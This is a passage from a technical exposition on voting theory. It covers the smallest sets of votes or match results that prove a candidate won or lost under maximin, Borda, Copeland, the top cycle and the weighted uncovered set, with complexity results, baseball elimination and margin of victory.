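Contet and colleagues' results show that, for all three rules, certificate size cannot help to choose among several winners, even if a shorter proof might suggest a clearer win. For the top cycle and the uncovered set, every winner has certificate size *m* − 1. For the Copeland rule, the size depends only on *m* and the winner's score, and all Copeland winners have the same score.

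In Example A, *a* has three wins and the other members of the uncovered set have two, but the shortest proof for each of these candidates has four results. The number of results that would have to change before a candidate stops winning can distinguish winners whose certificates have the same size.

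## The shortest proof that a candidate won, with weights

When comparisons carry vote counts, a proof can use only some of the votes in a contest. In Example B, three votes for *a* over *b* show that *a* won that contest, so the proof can leave out the two votes for *b*. Contet and colleagues therefore measure a support by the number of single votes it contains, each being one voter's preference between two candidates. They took this unit from research on bribery, where the measure is how many such preferences a briber would have to change.

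A partial weighted tournament contains some of the votes in each contest, and a completion gives each missing vote to one of the two candidates. Necessary winners and minimal supports are defined as before. A completion does not have to match any set of rankings, so someone who knew the votes came from rankings might need to see fewer of them.

Example B has six contests with five votes each, 30 votes in total. The smallest proof that *a* wins takes 9 votes under the maximin rule, 13 under the Borda rule and 7 for the weighted uncovered set.

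### Maximin: one bad contest for each rival

Suppose we know some of the votes and want to prove that *w* is a maximin winner. In the worst case for *w* against a rival *c*, *w* loses all the missing votes in its contests and *c* wins all the missing votes in its own. Then *w*'s score is *t*, the smallest number of known votes for *w* against any rival, and *c*'s score is *n* minus the largest number of known votes for any one opponent against *c*. So *w* is a necessary winner exactly when every rival has an opponent with at least *n* − *t* known votes against it.

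For each rival, the proof therefore needs *t* votes by *w* and *n* − *t* votes by some opponent. If these are different candidates, the rival costs *n* votes. If *w* itself has *n* − *t* votes over the rival and *t* is at most *n*/2, the same votes meet both requirements, which saves *t* votes. If *k* is the number of rivals for whom this is possible, the support has

*n*(*m* − 1) − *t* · *k*

votes. Having at least *n* − *t* votes over a rival is the same as losing at most *t* votes to it, so *k* counts the rivals to whom *w* loses at most *t* votes.

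A larger *t* saves more votes per rival and cannot reduce *k*, so the largest possible *t* is best. It cannot exceed *w*'s maximin score, and it need not exceed *n*/2, because ⌈*n*/2⌉ votes for *w* over each rival are already a complete proof. So *t* is the smaller of *w*'s score and ⌊*n*/2⌋. The opponents that the proof needs always exist, since no rival has a higher score than *w*.

In Example B, *a* has a score of 3 and ⌊5/2⌋ = 2, so *t* = 2. Candidate *a* loses at most two votes to each of its three rivals, so *k* = 3 and the certificate size is 15 − 6 = 9. The proof consists of three votes for *a* over each rival, which is enough to show that *a*'s score is at least 3 and that no rival's score is above 2.

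Minimal supports for the same winner can have different sizes, unlike for the uncovered set. Contet and colleagues give a minimal support of 13 votes for the same candidate, which can consist of three votes for *a* over *b*, two for *a* over *c*, two for *a* over *d*, three for *b* over *c* and three for *c* over *d*. These votes guarantee a score of only 2 for *a*, but they also limit each rival to 2. Leaving out any vote would break the proof, so removing votes one at a time from the complete tournament may end with 13 votes instead of 9.

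Certificate size can also distinguish between maximin winners. In the three-voter version of Example A, every contest ends 2 to 1. Every candidate loses at least one contest, so all five have a maximin score of 1 and are maximin winners. Here *t* = 1 and *k* is the number of contests a candidate wins, so the certificate size is 12 minus the Copeland score. It is 9 for *a*, 10 for *b*, *c* and *e*, and 11 for *d*.

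In general, the size lies between ⌈*n*/2⌉(*m* − 1) and *n*(*m* − 1). It reaches the lower bound when *w* gets at least half the votes against everyone, and the upper bound when *k* or *t* is zero. An algorithm can find a smallest support in linear time, O(*m*² log *n*).

### Borda: every rival must lose as many votes as the winner

Under the Borda rule, one bad contest may not rule out a rival. The condition is the same as for the Copeland rule, but it counts votes instead of results. Candidate *w* is a necessary winner exactly when, for every rival, the known votes for *w* and the known votes against the rival add up to at least *n*(*m* − 1).

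Let *r* be the number of votes that *w* lost in the full tournament. If the proof includes all of *w*'s votes, *w*'s total is *n*(*m* − 1) − *r*, so the proof must show that each rival lost at least *r* votes. In Example B, *a* lost two votes to *b* and two to *c*, so *r* = 4.

The 11 votes for *a* give *b* and *c* three losses each and *d* five. Candidates *b* and *c* each need one more loss, for example from a vote for *d* over *b* and a vote for *b* over *c*. Together, these 13 votes prove that *a* has a total of at least 11, *b* and *c* have at most 11 each, and *d* has at most 10.

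No proof can consist of only 12 votes, with four losses for each of the three rivals. Four losses per rival are enough only if the proof includes all of *a*'s votes, but five of those are against *d*, so the total exceeds 12. If the proof leaves out any of *a*'s votes, every rival needs at least five losses, which takes at least 15 votes.

The same reasoning works whenever *w* has at most *r* votes over some rival. While some rival still needs losses to other candidates, adding another vote for *w* never lengthens the smallest proof. The candidate who lost that vote may not need another loss, but the vote raises *w*'s guaranteed total by one, so the rival who still needed losses to others needs one fewer. We can therefore include all of *w*'s votes and then add other votes against each rival who has fewer than *r* losses. The certificate size is the sum, over all rivals *c*, of the larger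 of μ(*w*,*c*) and *r*.

The simpler formula (*m* − 1)*r* is always a lower bound on the size. When *w* lost at least one vote, the formula is exact only if *w* has at most *r* votes over every rival. Under the Copeland rule, no candidate can have more than one vote over another, so this condition holds unless *w* is a Condorcet winner. In Example B, the condition fails because *a* has five votes over *d*.

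If *w* has more than *r* votes over every rival, its own votes are more than enough, and the proof can leave some of them out. Two limits then determine the size:

- Let *q* be the smallest number of votes that *w* has over any rival. With only *w*'s votes in the proof, at most *q* of them are against that rival, so the proof needs at least *n*(*m* − 1) − *q* votes.
- There is one inequality for each of the *m* − 1 rivals. A vote for *w* adds 1 to the left side of every inequality and another 1 for the rival who lost it, which adds *m* to the sum of the left sides. The sum must reach *n*(*m* − 1)², so the proof needs at least *n*(*m* − 1)²/*m* votes.

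The certificate size is the larger of the two limits, rounded up. For example, if five voters all rank *w* first among four candidates, the limits are 10 and 11.25, so the certificate needs 12 of *w*'s 15 votes. Four votes over each rival are enough, because *w* then has at least 12 votes and each rival has at most 11. Under the maximin rule, a certificate for the same election needs only nine votes.

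Two Borda winners can have certificates of different sizes. Suppose three voters rank *y*, *x*, *z*, one ranks *x*, *y*, *z* and one ranks *x*, *z*, *y*. Then *x* and *y* each have a Borda score of 7 and lose three votes in total across their pairwise comparisons.

| Winner | Votes over the other winner | Votes over *z* | Certificate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 | 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| *y* | 3 | 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

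*y*'s own seven votes are enough to prove that it won. A proof that *x* won must include *z*'s only vote over *y* as well as *x*'s own votes, because *x*'s votes give *y* just two losses.

A winner may also have several smallest supports. In the earlier election where three voters ranked *a*, *b*, *c* and two ranked *b*, *c*, *a*, the Borda winner *b* has certificate size 8. One smallest support contains all seven votes for *b* and one vote for *c* over *a*. Another contains six votes for *b*, leaving out one of the votes for *b* over *c*, and two votes for *c* over *a*. Contet and colleagues prefer the first, as they would for the Copeland rule, because an explanation should emphasise how well the winner did rather than how badly its opponents did.

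As with the Copeland rule, close results need long proofs. If all candidates have the same total, the proof can leave out only *w*'s own losses, and Contet and colleagues note that this leaves almost the whole tournament. With ten candidates, the proof contains 90% of the votes. Under the maximin rule, a proof never needs more than *n*(*m* − 1) votes, which is 20% of the votes with ten candidates, because one contest is enough to limit a rival's score.

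### The weighted uncovered set: majorities and go-betweens

A rival *c* weighted covers *w* only if *c* beats *w* and gets at least as many votes as *w* against every third candidate. A proof that *w* is in the weighted uncovered set must therefore show, for every rival *c*, either that *c* does not beat *w* or that *w* gets more votes than *c* against some third candidate.

One is to show that *w* has a majority over *c*. The other is to find a go-between *x* against whom *w* gets more votes than *c* does. Since *c* gets *n* − μ(*x*,*c*) votes against *x*, this means that

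μ(*w*,*x*) + μ(*x*,*c*) ≥ *n* + 1.

The proof must contain enough votes for *w* over *x* and for *x* over *c* to reach this sum. If the known votes provide neither a majority nor a go-between for some rival *c*, we can give every missing vote in *w*'s contests to *w*'s opponent and every missing vote in *c*'s contests to *c*. Then *c* covers *w*, so *w* is not a necessary winner. Under Döring and Peters's definition, a tie between *w* and *c* is also enough.

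In Example B, showing a majority for *a* over each rival takes three votes per rival, or nine in total. A proof that uses *d* as an intermediate takes only seven. Five of these are the votes for *a* over *d*, which all five voters prefer, and they show that *d* does not cover *a*. Adding one vote for *d* over *b* brings the sum for *b* to 6, and one vote for *d* over *c* does the same for *c*.

Neither *b* nor *c* covers *a*, because *a* got all five votes against *d* while *b* and *c* each got at most four. This makes *d*, the candidate with the lowest Borda total, the most useful one for the proof. A candidate who lost unanimously to *w* needs only one vote against each other rival to serve as a go-between.

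Proofs can be much longer if *w* has only weak results. Suppose four teams play one another five times. Team *w* loses 4 to 1 to each of *x*, *y* and *z*, while *x* wins all five matches against *y*, *y* all five against *z*, and *z* all five against *x*. Team *w* is still in the weighted uncovered set. Team *x* does not cover it, for example, because *w* beats *z* once and *x* never does.

There is only one way to rule out each rival. For *x*, the proof needs *w*'s win over *z* and all five of *z*'s wins over *x*. The other two rivals also need six results each, and no result helps rule out more than one rival. The proof therefore needs 18 of the 30 results, all except *w*'s 12 losses.

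### Choosing go-betweens is as hard as Set Cover

For the maximin and Borda rules, we can use the formulas above to choose which votes to include. For the weighted uncovered set, we must also choose go-betweens, and the same candidate may be the go-between for many rivals. Contet and colleagues proved that, for this rule, deciding whether a support of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for every fixed *n* ≥ 2.

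The problem is in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed support by looking for a majority or a go-between against each rival. Explanations of classifiers can be harder to find. Contet and colleagues point out that deciding whether a small abductive explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for arbitrary classifiers. Such an explanation must work for every possible value of the other features, and there may be no fast way to check this.

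The hardness proof reduces from Set Cover, another problem on Karp's 1972 list. An instance consists of *p* elements, *q* sets that together contain all the elements, and a number *k*. The question is whether some *k* of the sets together contain all the elements. We can assume that no single set contains them all.

The reduction creates one candidate for each element, one for each set, and the candidate *w* whose win we want to prove. Each contest has two votes, and the table shows how many go to the candidate in the row.

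| | against *w* | against element *f* | against set *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | – | 0 | 2 |
| element *e* | 2 | 1 | 1 if *T* contains *e*, otherwise 2 |
| set *S* | 0 | 1 if *S* contains *f*, otherwise 0 | 1 |

With *n* = 2, a go-between needs a sum of at least 3. Since *w* has no votes over any element, the proof needs a go-between for every element. An element cannot be the go-between, because *w* has no votes over it and it has at most two over any other candidate, which gives a sum of at most 2. So the go-between must be a set that contains the element, and the proof must include both of *w*'s votes over that set and the set's one vote over the element.

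Call a set chosen if the proof includes both of *w*'s votes over it. The chosen sets must together contain all the elements. Each chosen set costs two votes, which also prove that *w* has a majority over it. Every other set costs one vote, because any chosen set can be its go-between. Each element also costs one vote. If *k* sets are chosen, the total is

2*k* + (*q* − *k*) + *p* = *p* + *q* + *k*.

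So *w* has a support of at most *p* + *q* + *k* votes exactly when *k* sets can cover all the elements. If a tie also stops a set from covering *w*, one vote for *w* over an unchosen set can replace the vote through a go-between without changing the total.

For example, take the elements 1 to 4 and the sets *A* = {1, 2}, *B* = {3, 4} and *C* = {2, 3}. The tournament has eight candidates and 56 votes. No single set contains all four elements, but *A* and *B* together do. The smallest support therefore has 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 votes:

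- two votes for *w* over *A* and two for *w* over *B*;
- one vote for *A* over each of 1 and 2, and one for *B* over each of 3 and 4;
- one vote for *A* over *C*.

Another support uses all three sets, with *C* as the go-between for element 2. It has 10 votes, six for *w* over the sets and four for the sets over the elements. No vote can be removed, since each set is the only go-between for some element. An algorithm that removes unnecessary votes one at a time may stop at this support and miss the one with nine votes.

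*w* is a winner in such a tournament because every element belongs to some set. To find the shortest proof, however, we need to know how few sets are enough to cover every element.

### Why one voter is easy and two are hard

Every proof needs at least one vote against each rival. With a single voter, one vote is also enough to make a rival a go-between, since *w*'s vote over *x* and *x*'s vote over *c* add up to 2. The proof therefore takes *m* − 1 votes however many go-betweens it uses.

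With two voters, the proof can need only one vote for a rival if it uses a go-between, but in this reduction a candidate can be a go-between only if the proof includes two votes for *w* over that candidate. The size of the proof now depends on the number of go-betweens, and minimising that number is Set Cover.

The construction also works for more voters. Let *w* get all *n* votes against each set and none against any element. Let each set get one vote over each of its elements and none over other elements, and let any two sets each get at least one vote over the other. Each chosen set then adds *n* votes to the support, while each unchosen set and each element still adds one. The smallest support therefore has *p* + *q* + (*n* − 1)*k* votes, where *k* is the size of the smallest cover.

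Two voters with rankings could not have produced the original tournament. Both would have to rank every element above *w* and *w* above every set, and therefore every element above every set, but each set gets one of the two votes against each of its own elements. The reduction does apply to a league in which each pair of teams plays twice.

The problem is still hard if the votes must come from rankings. McGarvey's method produces the same wins and ties with two voters for each pair that does not tie. If there are *n* voters, the winner of each pair gets *n*/2 + 1 votes, and candidates who tie get *n*/2 each. The same candidates can serve as go-betweens, because *w*'s *n*/2 + 1 votes over a set and the set's *n*/2 votes over one of its elements add up to exactly *n* + 1. The smallest support has (*p* + *q*)*n*/2 + *k* votes, so computing its size still gives the size of the smallest cover.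 In the example, 13 pairs do not tie, so there are 26 voters and the smallest support has 7 × 13 + 2 = 93 votes.

### Approximating the smallest support

Contet and colleagues proved that the certificate size for the weighted uncovered set lies between *n* + *m* − 2 and (*n* + 1)(*m* − 1) when there are at least two voters and three candidates.

For the upper bound, showing that the candidate has a majority over a rival, or a go-between for that rival, takes at most *n* + 1 votes. From a minimal support, we can keep just the votes needed to show one of these for each rival. Those votes still prove that the candidate wins, so a minimal support contains no others. Every minimal support, not only the smallest, therefore has at most (*n* + 1)(*m* − 1) votes.

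For the lower bound, suppose the proof uses a go-between *x* for some rival *c*. This takes at least *n* + 1 votes, all against *x* or *c*. Each of the other *m* − 3 rivals needs at least one vote against it, so the total is at least *n* + *m* − 2. If the proof uses only majorities, it needs more than *n*/2 votes against each of the *m* − 1 rivals, which also totals at least *n* + *m* − 2.

Both bounds are attainable. The smallest support in Example B has 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 votes, and the smallest support for the team that lost every contest 4 to 1 has 6 × 3 = 18 votes.

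Together, the bounds give a simple approximation. We can start with the full tournament and remove votes until every remaining vote is needed. The result is at most (*n* + 1)(*m* − 1)/(*n* + *m* − 2) times as large as the smallest support. This factor is never more than the smaller of *n* + 1 and *m* − 1. In the Set Cover example with two votes per contest, the factor is 21/8, or about 2.6, although the support with ten votes was only 11% larger than the smallest.

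The guarantee is weak when there are many voters and candidates, and there is a limit to how much it can be improved. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a cover of *p* elements that is within a factor of 0.99 ln *p* of the smallest. In the construction for more voters, the term (*n* − 1)*k* dominates if *n* is much larger than *p* + *q*, so the size of a support is almost proportional to the number of chosen sets. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the smallest support to within a factor much smaller than 0.99 ln *p* would therefore approximate Set Cover better than is possible unless P = NP.

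### Bounds for all six rules

The following table gives the smallest and largest possible certificate sizes when there are at least three candidates and, for the weighted uncovered set, at least two voters. The last column gives these sizes for 10 candidates and 101 voters, where the tournament has 45 results and 4,545 votes.

| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound | 10 candidates, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
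| Top cycle | *m* − 1 | *m* − 1 | 9 results |
| Uncovered set | *m* − 1 | *m* − 1 | 9 results |
| Copeland | *m* − 1 | (*m* − 1)⌊(*m* − 1)/2⌋ | 9 to 36 results |
| Borda | ⌈*n*(*m* − 1)²/*m*⌉ | (*m* − 1)⌊*n*(*m* − 1)/2⌋ | 819 to 4,086 votes |
| Maximin | ⌈*n*/2⌉(*m* − 1) | *n*(*m* − 1) | 459 to 909 votes |
| Weighted uncovered set | *n* + *m* − 2 | (*n* + 1)(*m* − 1) | 109 to 918 votes |

The first three rows count results and the last three count votes. To compare them, suppose each result is a majority decision that someone must also verify. Proving one result takes 51 of the 101 votes, because with fewer the majority could still go either way. A proof for the top cycle or the uncovered set then takes 9 × 51 = 459 votes, and one for the Copeland rule takes between 459 and 1,836.

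With an odd number of voters, the 459 votes that prove a candidate is in the ordinary uncovered set also prove membership of the weighted one, so only candidates outside the ordinary set can need more than 459. If all 101 voters prefer *w* to some candidate who has at least one vote over each of the other eight, 109 votes are enough to prove that *w* is in the weighted set.

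## Proofs that a candidate lost, and winners of unfinished tournaments

In Example A, *d* lost to *a*, *c* and *e*. These three results are enough to prove that *d* is not a Copeland winner. *d* has at most one win, but the five candidates average two wins each over the ten matches, so at least one candidate has two or more.

A candidate is a possible winner of a partial tournament if it wins in at least one completion, and a necessary loser if it wins in none. The three results above make *d* a necessary loser under the Copeland rule. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) notes that a candidate is certain to be the only winner exactly when no other candidate is a possible winner. The eight results that prove *a* is the only Copeland winner in Example A therefore also prove that the other four candidates lost.

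In August 2026 Contet and colleagues extended their work on minimal supports to necessary losers. They cite research on procedural justice that found explanations matter most to people who dislike the outcome. A proof that another candidate won may not show these people that their own candidate lost, because most of these rules can select several winners.

### Who can still win?

Aziz and colleagues determined how hard it is to answer three questions about a partial tournament.

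| Rule | Can this candidate win? | Must this candidate win? | Can exactly this set win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | P | P | P |
| Top cycle | P | P | P |
| Uncovered set | P | P | NP-complete |
| Borda | P | P | P |
| Maximin | P | P | P |
| Ranked pairs with a fixed order for ties | NP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

For the top cycle and the uncovered set, an algorithm can fill in the missing results in the candidate's favour. Candidate *x* can be in the top cycle exactly when it can reach everyone through a chain of known wins or missing results. For the uncovered set, the algorithm counts all of *x*'s missing matches as wins for *x*. It then does the same for the candidates *x* beats in their missing matches against the rest, and checks whether *x* reaches everyone in at most two wins.

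Suppose we know that *a* beat *b*, *c* and *d*, and that *e* beat *d*. Candidate *d* can still beat only *b* and *c*, but both lost to *a*, so *d* cannot reach *a* in two wins. These four results prove that *d* is not in the uncovered set.

Deciding whether a given set can be exactly the uncovered set is harder, because the missing results must also keep everybody else out. The NP-hardness proof reduces from satisfiability. Each variable has two candidates, who have not yet played each other or a third candidate shared by all the variables. These three matches must form a cycle to produce the given set of winners, and the cycle's two directions stand for true and false.

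When ties are broken in a fixed order, the ranked pairs winner of a complete tournament is easy to compute, but missing votes make the problem hard again. Aziz and colleagues adapt Brill and Fischer's reduction to eight voters and leave out six of the eight votes between each literal and its partner. How these votes are filled in determines which literals are true, as the order of the ties did in the original reduction.

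Possible winners are harder to recognise from incomplete ballots than from incomplete tournaments. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved that recognising possible Copeland, Borda and maximin winners is NP-hard when voters have ranked only some of the candidates. In a partial tournament each missing vote can go either way, but a voter who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* must also prefer *x* to *z*. A candidate who loses in every completion of the partial tournament also loses in every completion of the ballots, so the partial tournament can still be used to rule out candidates quickly.

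### Elimination in baseball

Under the Borda rule, a candidate that gets all its missing votes may still lose, because the missing votes between its rivals must each go to one of them and may push a rival ahead. Sports fans face the same problem when they ask whether a team can still finish first.

In *Baseball Elimination*, Wayne works through the standings of one division on 30 August 1996. Detroit had 49 wins and 27 games left, so it could finish with at most 76 wins. The table shows how many more games each rival could win without passing that total.

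| Team | Wins | Wins it could still add |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 75 | 1 |
| Baltimore | 71 | 5 |
| Boston | 69 | 7 |
| Toronto | 63 | 13 |

No rival had yet passed 76 wins, but the four still had 27 games to play against one another. They could win only 26 more games in total without one of them passing 76, so at least one was bound to finish ahead of Detroit.

Comparing the two totals can fail to show that a team is eliminated. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Baseball Elimination* (2015) changes the numbers slightly, so that the four rivals have 26 games left among themselves and room for exactly 26 wins. Detroit is still out, because New York, Baltimore and Boston have 14 games left against one another and room for only 13 wins. Toronto's spare room does not help, because Toronto plays in none of those 14 games.

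A maximum-flow algorithm finds such bottlenecks in polynomial time. It sends each remaining game between two rivals through a network to one of them as a win, and each rival can accept only as many wins as it can take without overtaking the team in question. That team can still finish first exactly when the network can carry all the games. Aziz and colleagues use an equivalent matching problem for the Borda rule, of which the Copeland rule is the one-voter case.

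The method depends on every game awarding the same total number of points. In European football, a win is worth three points and a draw gives each team one, so the total varies, and the elimination problem is NP-complete.

### A group that is too strong on average

Benjamin Schwartz (not the Thomas Schwartz of the tournament equilibrium set) used flows to solve the elimination problem in 1966. Under his condition, as Contet and colleagues restate it for the Borda rule, a candidate *l* is a necessary loser exactly when some group of rivals is certain to have a higher average total than *l* can reach. The four teams in the baseball example had 278 wins and 27 games left among themselves, so their final average would be at least 305/4 = 76.25.

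In a group of *k* candidates, every vote in a contest between two members goes to a member, so the group's average total is at least *n*(*k* − 1)/2 plus 1/*k* of its known votes over outsiders. The highest total *l* can reach is *n*(*m* − 1) minus the known votes against it.

*New property and a faster algorithm for baseball elimination* (1999) proves that a team can no longer finish first exactly when its best total, meaning its wins plus its remaining games, falls below a threshold that is the same for every team. Wayne's proof starts with a group of teams whose guaranteed average number of wins exceeds team *j*'s best total, which rules out *j*. It then shows that any team *i* whose best total is no higher than *j*'s is also out. If *i* is outside the group, the same group rules it out. If *i* is in the group, removing it lowers the group's guaranteed total by at most *i*'s best total.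 That is less than the average, so the remaining teams have a higher average and rule out *i*.

Under the Borda and Copeland rules, a candidate's best possible total depends only on its known losses. So in any partial tournament, if one candidate is a necessary loser, so is every candidate with at least as many known losses.

### How few results prove a Copeland or Borda loss

Schwartz's condition also shows how short a proof of losing can be. If *l*'s Borda total is below the average of *n*(*m* − 1)/2, its own losses are enough, because somebody always reaches the average. The smallest proof then has

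⌈(*n*(*m* − 1) + 1)/2⌉

votes. Contet and colleagues showed that no proof can be shorter, whichever group of rivals it uses. With *n* = 1 the formula becomes ⌈*m*/2⌉, which gives three results for *d* in Example A.

Their separate statement for the Copeland rule gives this size only if *l* has fewer than ⌊(*m* − 1)/2⌋ wins. That condition is too strict when *m* is even. For example, a candidate with one win among four candidates does not meet it, yet two known losses prove that this candidate lost, because they leave it with at most one win and the average is 1.5. The Borda condition with *n* = 1 gives the correct answer.

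If *l*'s total is average or higher, the proof must also show that some rivals did well. It is always enough to show this for a single rival *c* with a higher total. The known votes for *c* and the known votes against *l* must add up to at least *n*(*m* − 1) + 1. A vote for *c* over *l* counts twice, so the proof needs at most *n*(*m* − 1) + 1 − μ(*c*,*l*) votes.

Under the Copeland rule, this gives *m* − 1 results if a candidate with a higher score beat *l*, and *m* results otherwise. In Example A, *a*'s three wins and *d*'s win over *b* prove that *b* lost, because *a* has at least three wins and *b* has at most two.

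Candidate *e* beat *a*, so a proof that compares only these two needs five results: *a*'s three wins and *e*'s two losses. A proof that compares *e* with a group needs only four. Suppose we know that *a* beat *d*, *b* beat *e*, and *c* beat both *d* and *e*. The three matches among *a*, *b* and *c* add three wins for the group, whatever their results, so the group has at least seven wins and one of its members has at least three. Since *e* lost to *b* and *c*, it has at most two wins and therefore lost the tournament.

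An algorithm that looks for the smallest proof has to consider such groups, and there are exponentially many. Contet and colleagues formulate the search as an integer program. They conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for both rules, but nobody has found one.

### One contest for each rival

Under the maximin rule, one bad contest is enough to give a rival a low score. Let *t* be the highest score *l* can still reach, which is *n* minus the largest number of known votes any rival has over *l*. If *t* is at least *n*/2, *l* can still win by at least tying every contest. Otherwise, *l* can win only if every rival gets at most *t* votes in some contest.

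Since *t* is less than *n*/2, only one of the two candidates in a contest can finish with at most *t* votes. Each rival therefore needs a separate contest in which it has at most *t* known votes. Aziz and colleagues test whether such an assignment exists by looking for a matching between rivals and contests.

Philip Hall's 1935 theorem implies that this fails exactly when some group of rivals has fewer suitable contests than members. Contet and colleagues use the theorem to work out the structure of such a group. Each suitable contest can be drawn as a link between its two candidates. Some connected part of the group must have fewer links than members, because otherwise the group would have enough contests. Connecting *k* candidates takes at least *k* − 1 links, so if this part has *k* members, it has exactly *k* − 1 links and is therefore a tree. No suitable contest leads out of the tree,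 because that would add a link without adding a member.

Hence *l* is a necessary loser exactly when there is a tree of rivals who each have more than *t* known votes in every one of their contests outside the tree. The *k* − 1 contests in the tree can keep at most *k* − 1 of its *k* members from scoring higher than *l*, so at least one member outscores *l*.

For example, suppose five voters compare *x*, *y* and *l*, and we know of three votes for *x* over *l* and three for *y* over *l*. Then *t* = 2. We don't know how anyone voted between *x* and *y*, but one of them must get at least three of those votes and so score at least 3. The six known votes therefore prove that *l* lost, without showing which of the two outscored it.

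The same argument works for the weighted uncovered set. To avoid being covered by a rival *c*, *l* must either beat *c* or get more votes than *c* against some third candidate *z*. Again, each rival needs a contest of its own, either with *l* or with some *z*. If no such assignment exists, there is a tree in which every member *c* has at least half the votes over *l* and satisfies

μ(*c*,*z*) + μ(*z*,*l*) ≥ *n*

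for every third candidate *z* not linked to *c*. With an even number of voters, at least one of these inequalities must be strict. In the example, whichever of *x* and *y* beats the other covers *l*, so the same six votes are enough.

Aziz and colleagues (2012) did not examine how hard it is to recognise possible winners under weighted versions of the uncovered set. With an odd number of voters, the matching test now recognises these winners in polynomial time.

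### Sizes for the maximin rule and the uncovered sets

The simplest tree consists of a single candidate *w*. Under the maximin rule, let *s* be *l*'s score and let *w* have a higher one. If *w* is also the candidate against whom *l* did worst, the smallest proof has

(*n* − *s*) + (*s* + 1)(*m* − 2)

votes when there are at least three candidates. The first term is for *w*'s votes over *l*, and the second for *s* + 1 votes over each other candidate. In Example B, five votes for *a* over *d* and one each over *b* and *c* prove that *d* lost. Proving that *b* lost takes nine votes, three for *a* over each rival.

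If nobody with a higher score than *l* gave *l* its worst result, the proof can combine *n* − *s* votes for one candidate over *l* with *s* + 1 votes for *w* over each rival. Contet and colleagues give this total as the exact size of the smallest proof, but it can be too high. Suppose five voters compare four candidates. Candidate *w* beats everyone 3 to 2, *y* beats *x* 4 to 1 and *l* 3 to 2, and *x* beats *l* 4 to 1. The formula gives 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 votes, but nine are enough, with three for *w* over each rival.

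For the weighted uncovered set, a proof that *c* covers *l* contains a majority for *c* over *l*. For every third candidate *z*, it also contains *n* votes that are either for *c* over *z* or for *z* over *l*. The total is

*n*(*m* − 2) + ⌈(*n* + 1)/2⌉.

With one voter this is *m* − 1, so for the ordinary uncovered set the smallest proof that a candidate lost always has *m* − 1 results. In Example A, the four results that exclude *d* are such a proof, consisting of *a*'s win over *d* and, for each other candidate, either a loss to *a* or a win over *d*.

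In Example B, proving that *b* is outside the weighted uncovered set takes 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 votes. The proof can consist of three votes for *a* over *b*, three for *a* over *c*, two for *c* over *b* and five for *a* over *d*. Proving that *a* is in the set takes only seven votes.

A tree of two candidates sometimes gives a shorter proof. In the example with *x*, *y* and *l*, it needs six votes, while showing that one particular rival covers *l* takes eight. If two rivals meet the conditions for a tree, using both saves

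Σμ(*z*,*l*) − *n*(*m* − 3) + ⌊*n*/2⌋

votes whenever this number is positive, where the sum runs over all the other candidates *z*. The number is positive exactly when *l* got fewer than ⌊*n*/2⌋ votes in total against these others. Larger trees never shorten the proof.

A proof that a candidate *l* lost needs only to show that one candidate covers *l*, or that at least one of a pair must cover *l*. An algorithm can therefore find the smallest such proof in polynomial time by trying every candidate and every pair. Finding the smallest proof that a candidate is in the weighted uncovered set is NP-hard, because it requires ruling out every rival and choosing go-betweens that each work for many rivals.

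### Why the top cycle is different

To prove that *l* is outside the top cycle, we need a group that excludes *l* and whose members all beat everyone outside the group. For a group of *k* members, this takes *k*(*m* − *k*) results. The group must consist of the first few strongly connected components of the tournament. The product is smallest for either the smallest such group, which is the top cycle, or the largest, which contains everyone whom *l* cannot reach.

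The certificate size is therefore *t*(*m* − *t*), where *t* is either the size of the top cycle or the number of candidates *l* can reach, including itself, whichever gives the smaller value. If *l* lost to everyone, *m* − 1 results are enough. If 100 candidates form two components of 50, proving that a candidate in the lower one lost takes 2,500 of the 4,950 results, while proving that a candidate in the top cycle won takes 99.

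The next table gives upper bounds on the size of the smallest proof that a candidate lost. The last two columns are for 10 candidates and 101 voters, with sizes measured in results for the first three rules and in votes for the others.

| Rule | Upper bound for losing | Losing | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | ⌈*m*/2⌉⌊*m*/2⌋ | 25 | 9 |
| Uncovered set | *m* − 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Copeland | *m* | 10 | 36 |
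| Borda | *n*(*m* − 1) + 1 | 910 | 4,086 |
| Maximin | ⌈(*n* + 1)/2⌉(*m* − 2) + *n* + 1 | 510 | 909 |
| Weighted uncovered set | *n*(*m* − 2) + ⌈(*n* + 1)/2⌉ | 859 | 918 |

The difference is largest for the Copeland and Borda rules, because a proof that a candidate won must limit the score of every rival, while a proof that it lost only has to show that one rival scored higher. For the top cycle, a chain of wins is enough to prove membership, but proving that *l* lost requires every result between the top cycle and the candidates outside it, since a single unknown result could place *l* in the top cycle.

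## How many reversed results it takes to change the winner

In Example A, *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* are all in the uncovered set, and the shortest proof for each has four results. But reversing *e*'s win over *a* removes *b*, *c* and *e* from the set, while no single reversal removes *a*. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong introduced a measure of this difference in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2020) and developed it further in *Margin of Victory for Tournament Solutions*. A winner's margin of victory is the smallest number of results whose reversal makes it lose. A loser's margin is minus the smallest number whose reversal makes it win.

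| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Uncovered set | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Top cycle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the Copeland rule, *a* has three wins and *b* has two. Reversing *a*'s win over *b* puts *b* ahead by 3 to 2, so *a*'s margin is 1. Even *d*, with a single win, is one reversal away from winning, because if *d* had beaten *a*, all five candidates would tie with two wins each.

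A winner *w* drops out of the uncovered set when some rival *y* covers it, which means that no route of one or two wins leads from *w* to *y*. Two such routes to the same rival never share a result, so breaking each one takes a separate reversal. Reversing *w*'s own win on each route is enough, because it creates no new route from *w*. The margin is therefore the smallest number of routes from *w* to any rival. The matrix *M*² + *M* + *I*, used earlier to find the uncovered candidates, already contains these numbers. Outside the diagonal, every entry in *a*'s row is 2, while the rows of *b*, *c* and *e* each contain a 1.

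### Certificates as hitting sets

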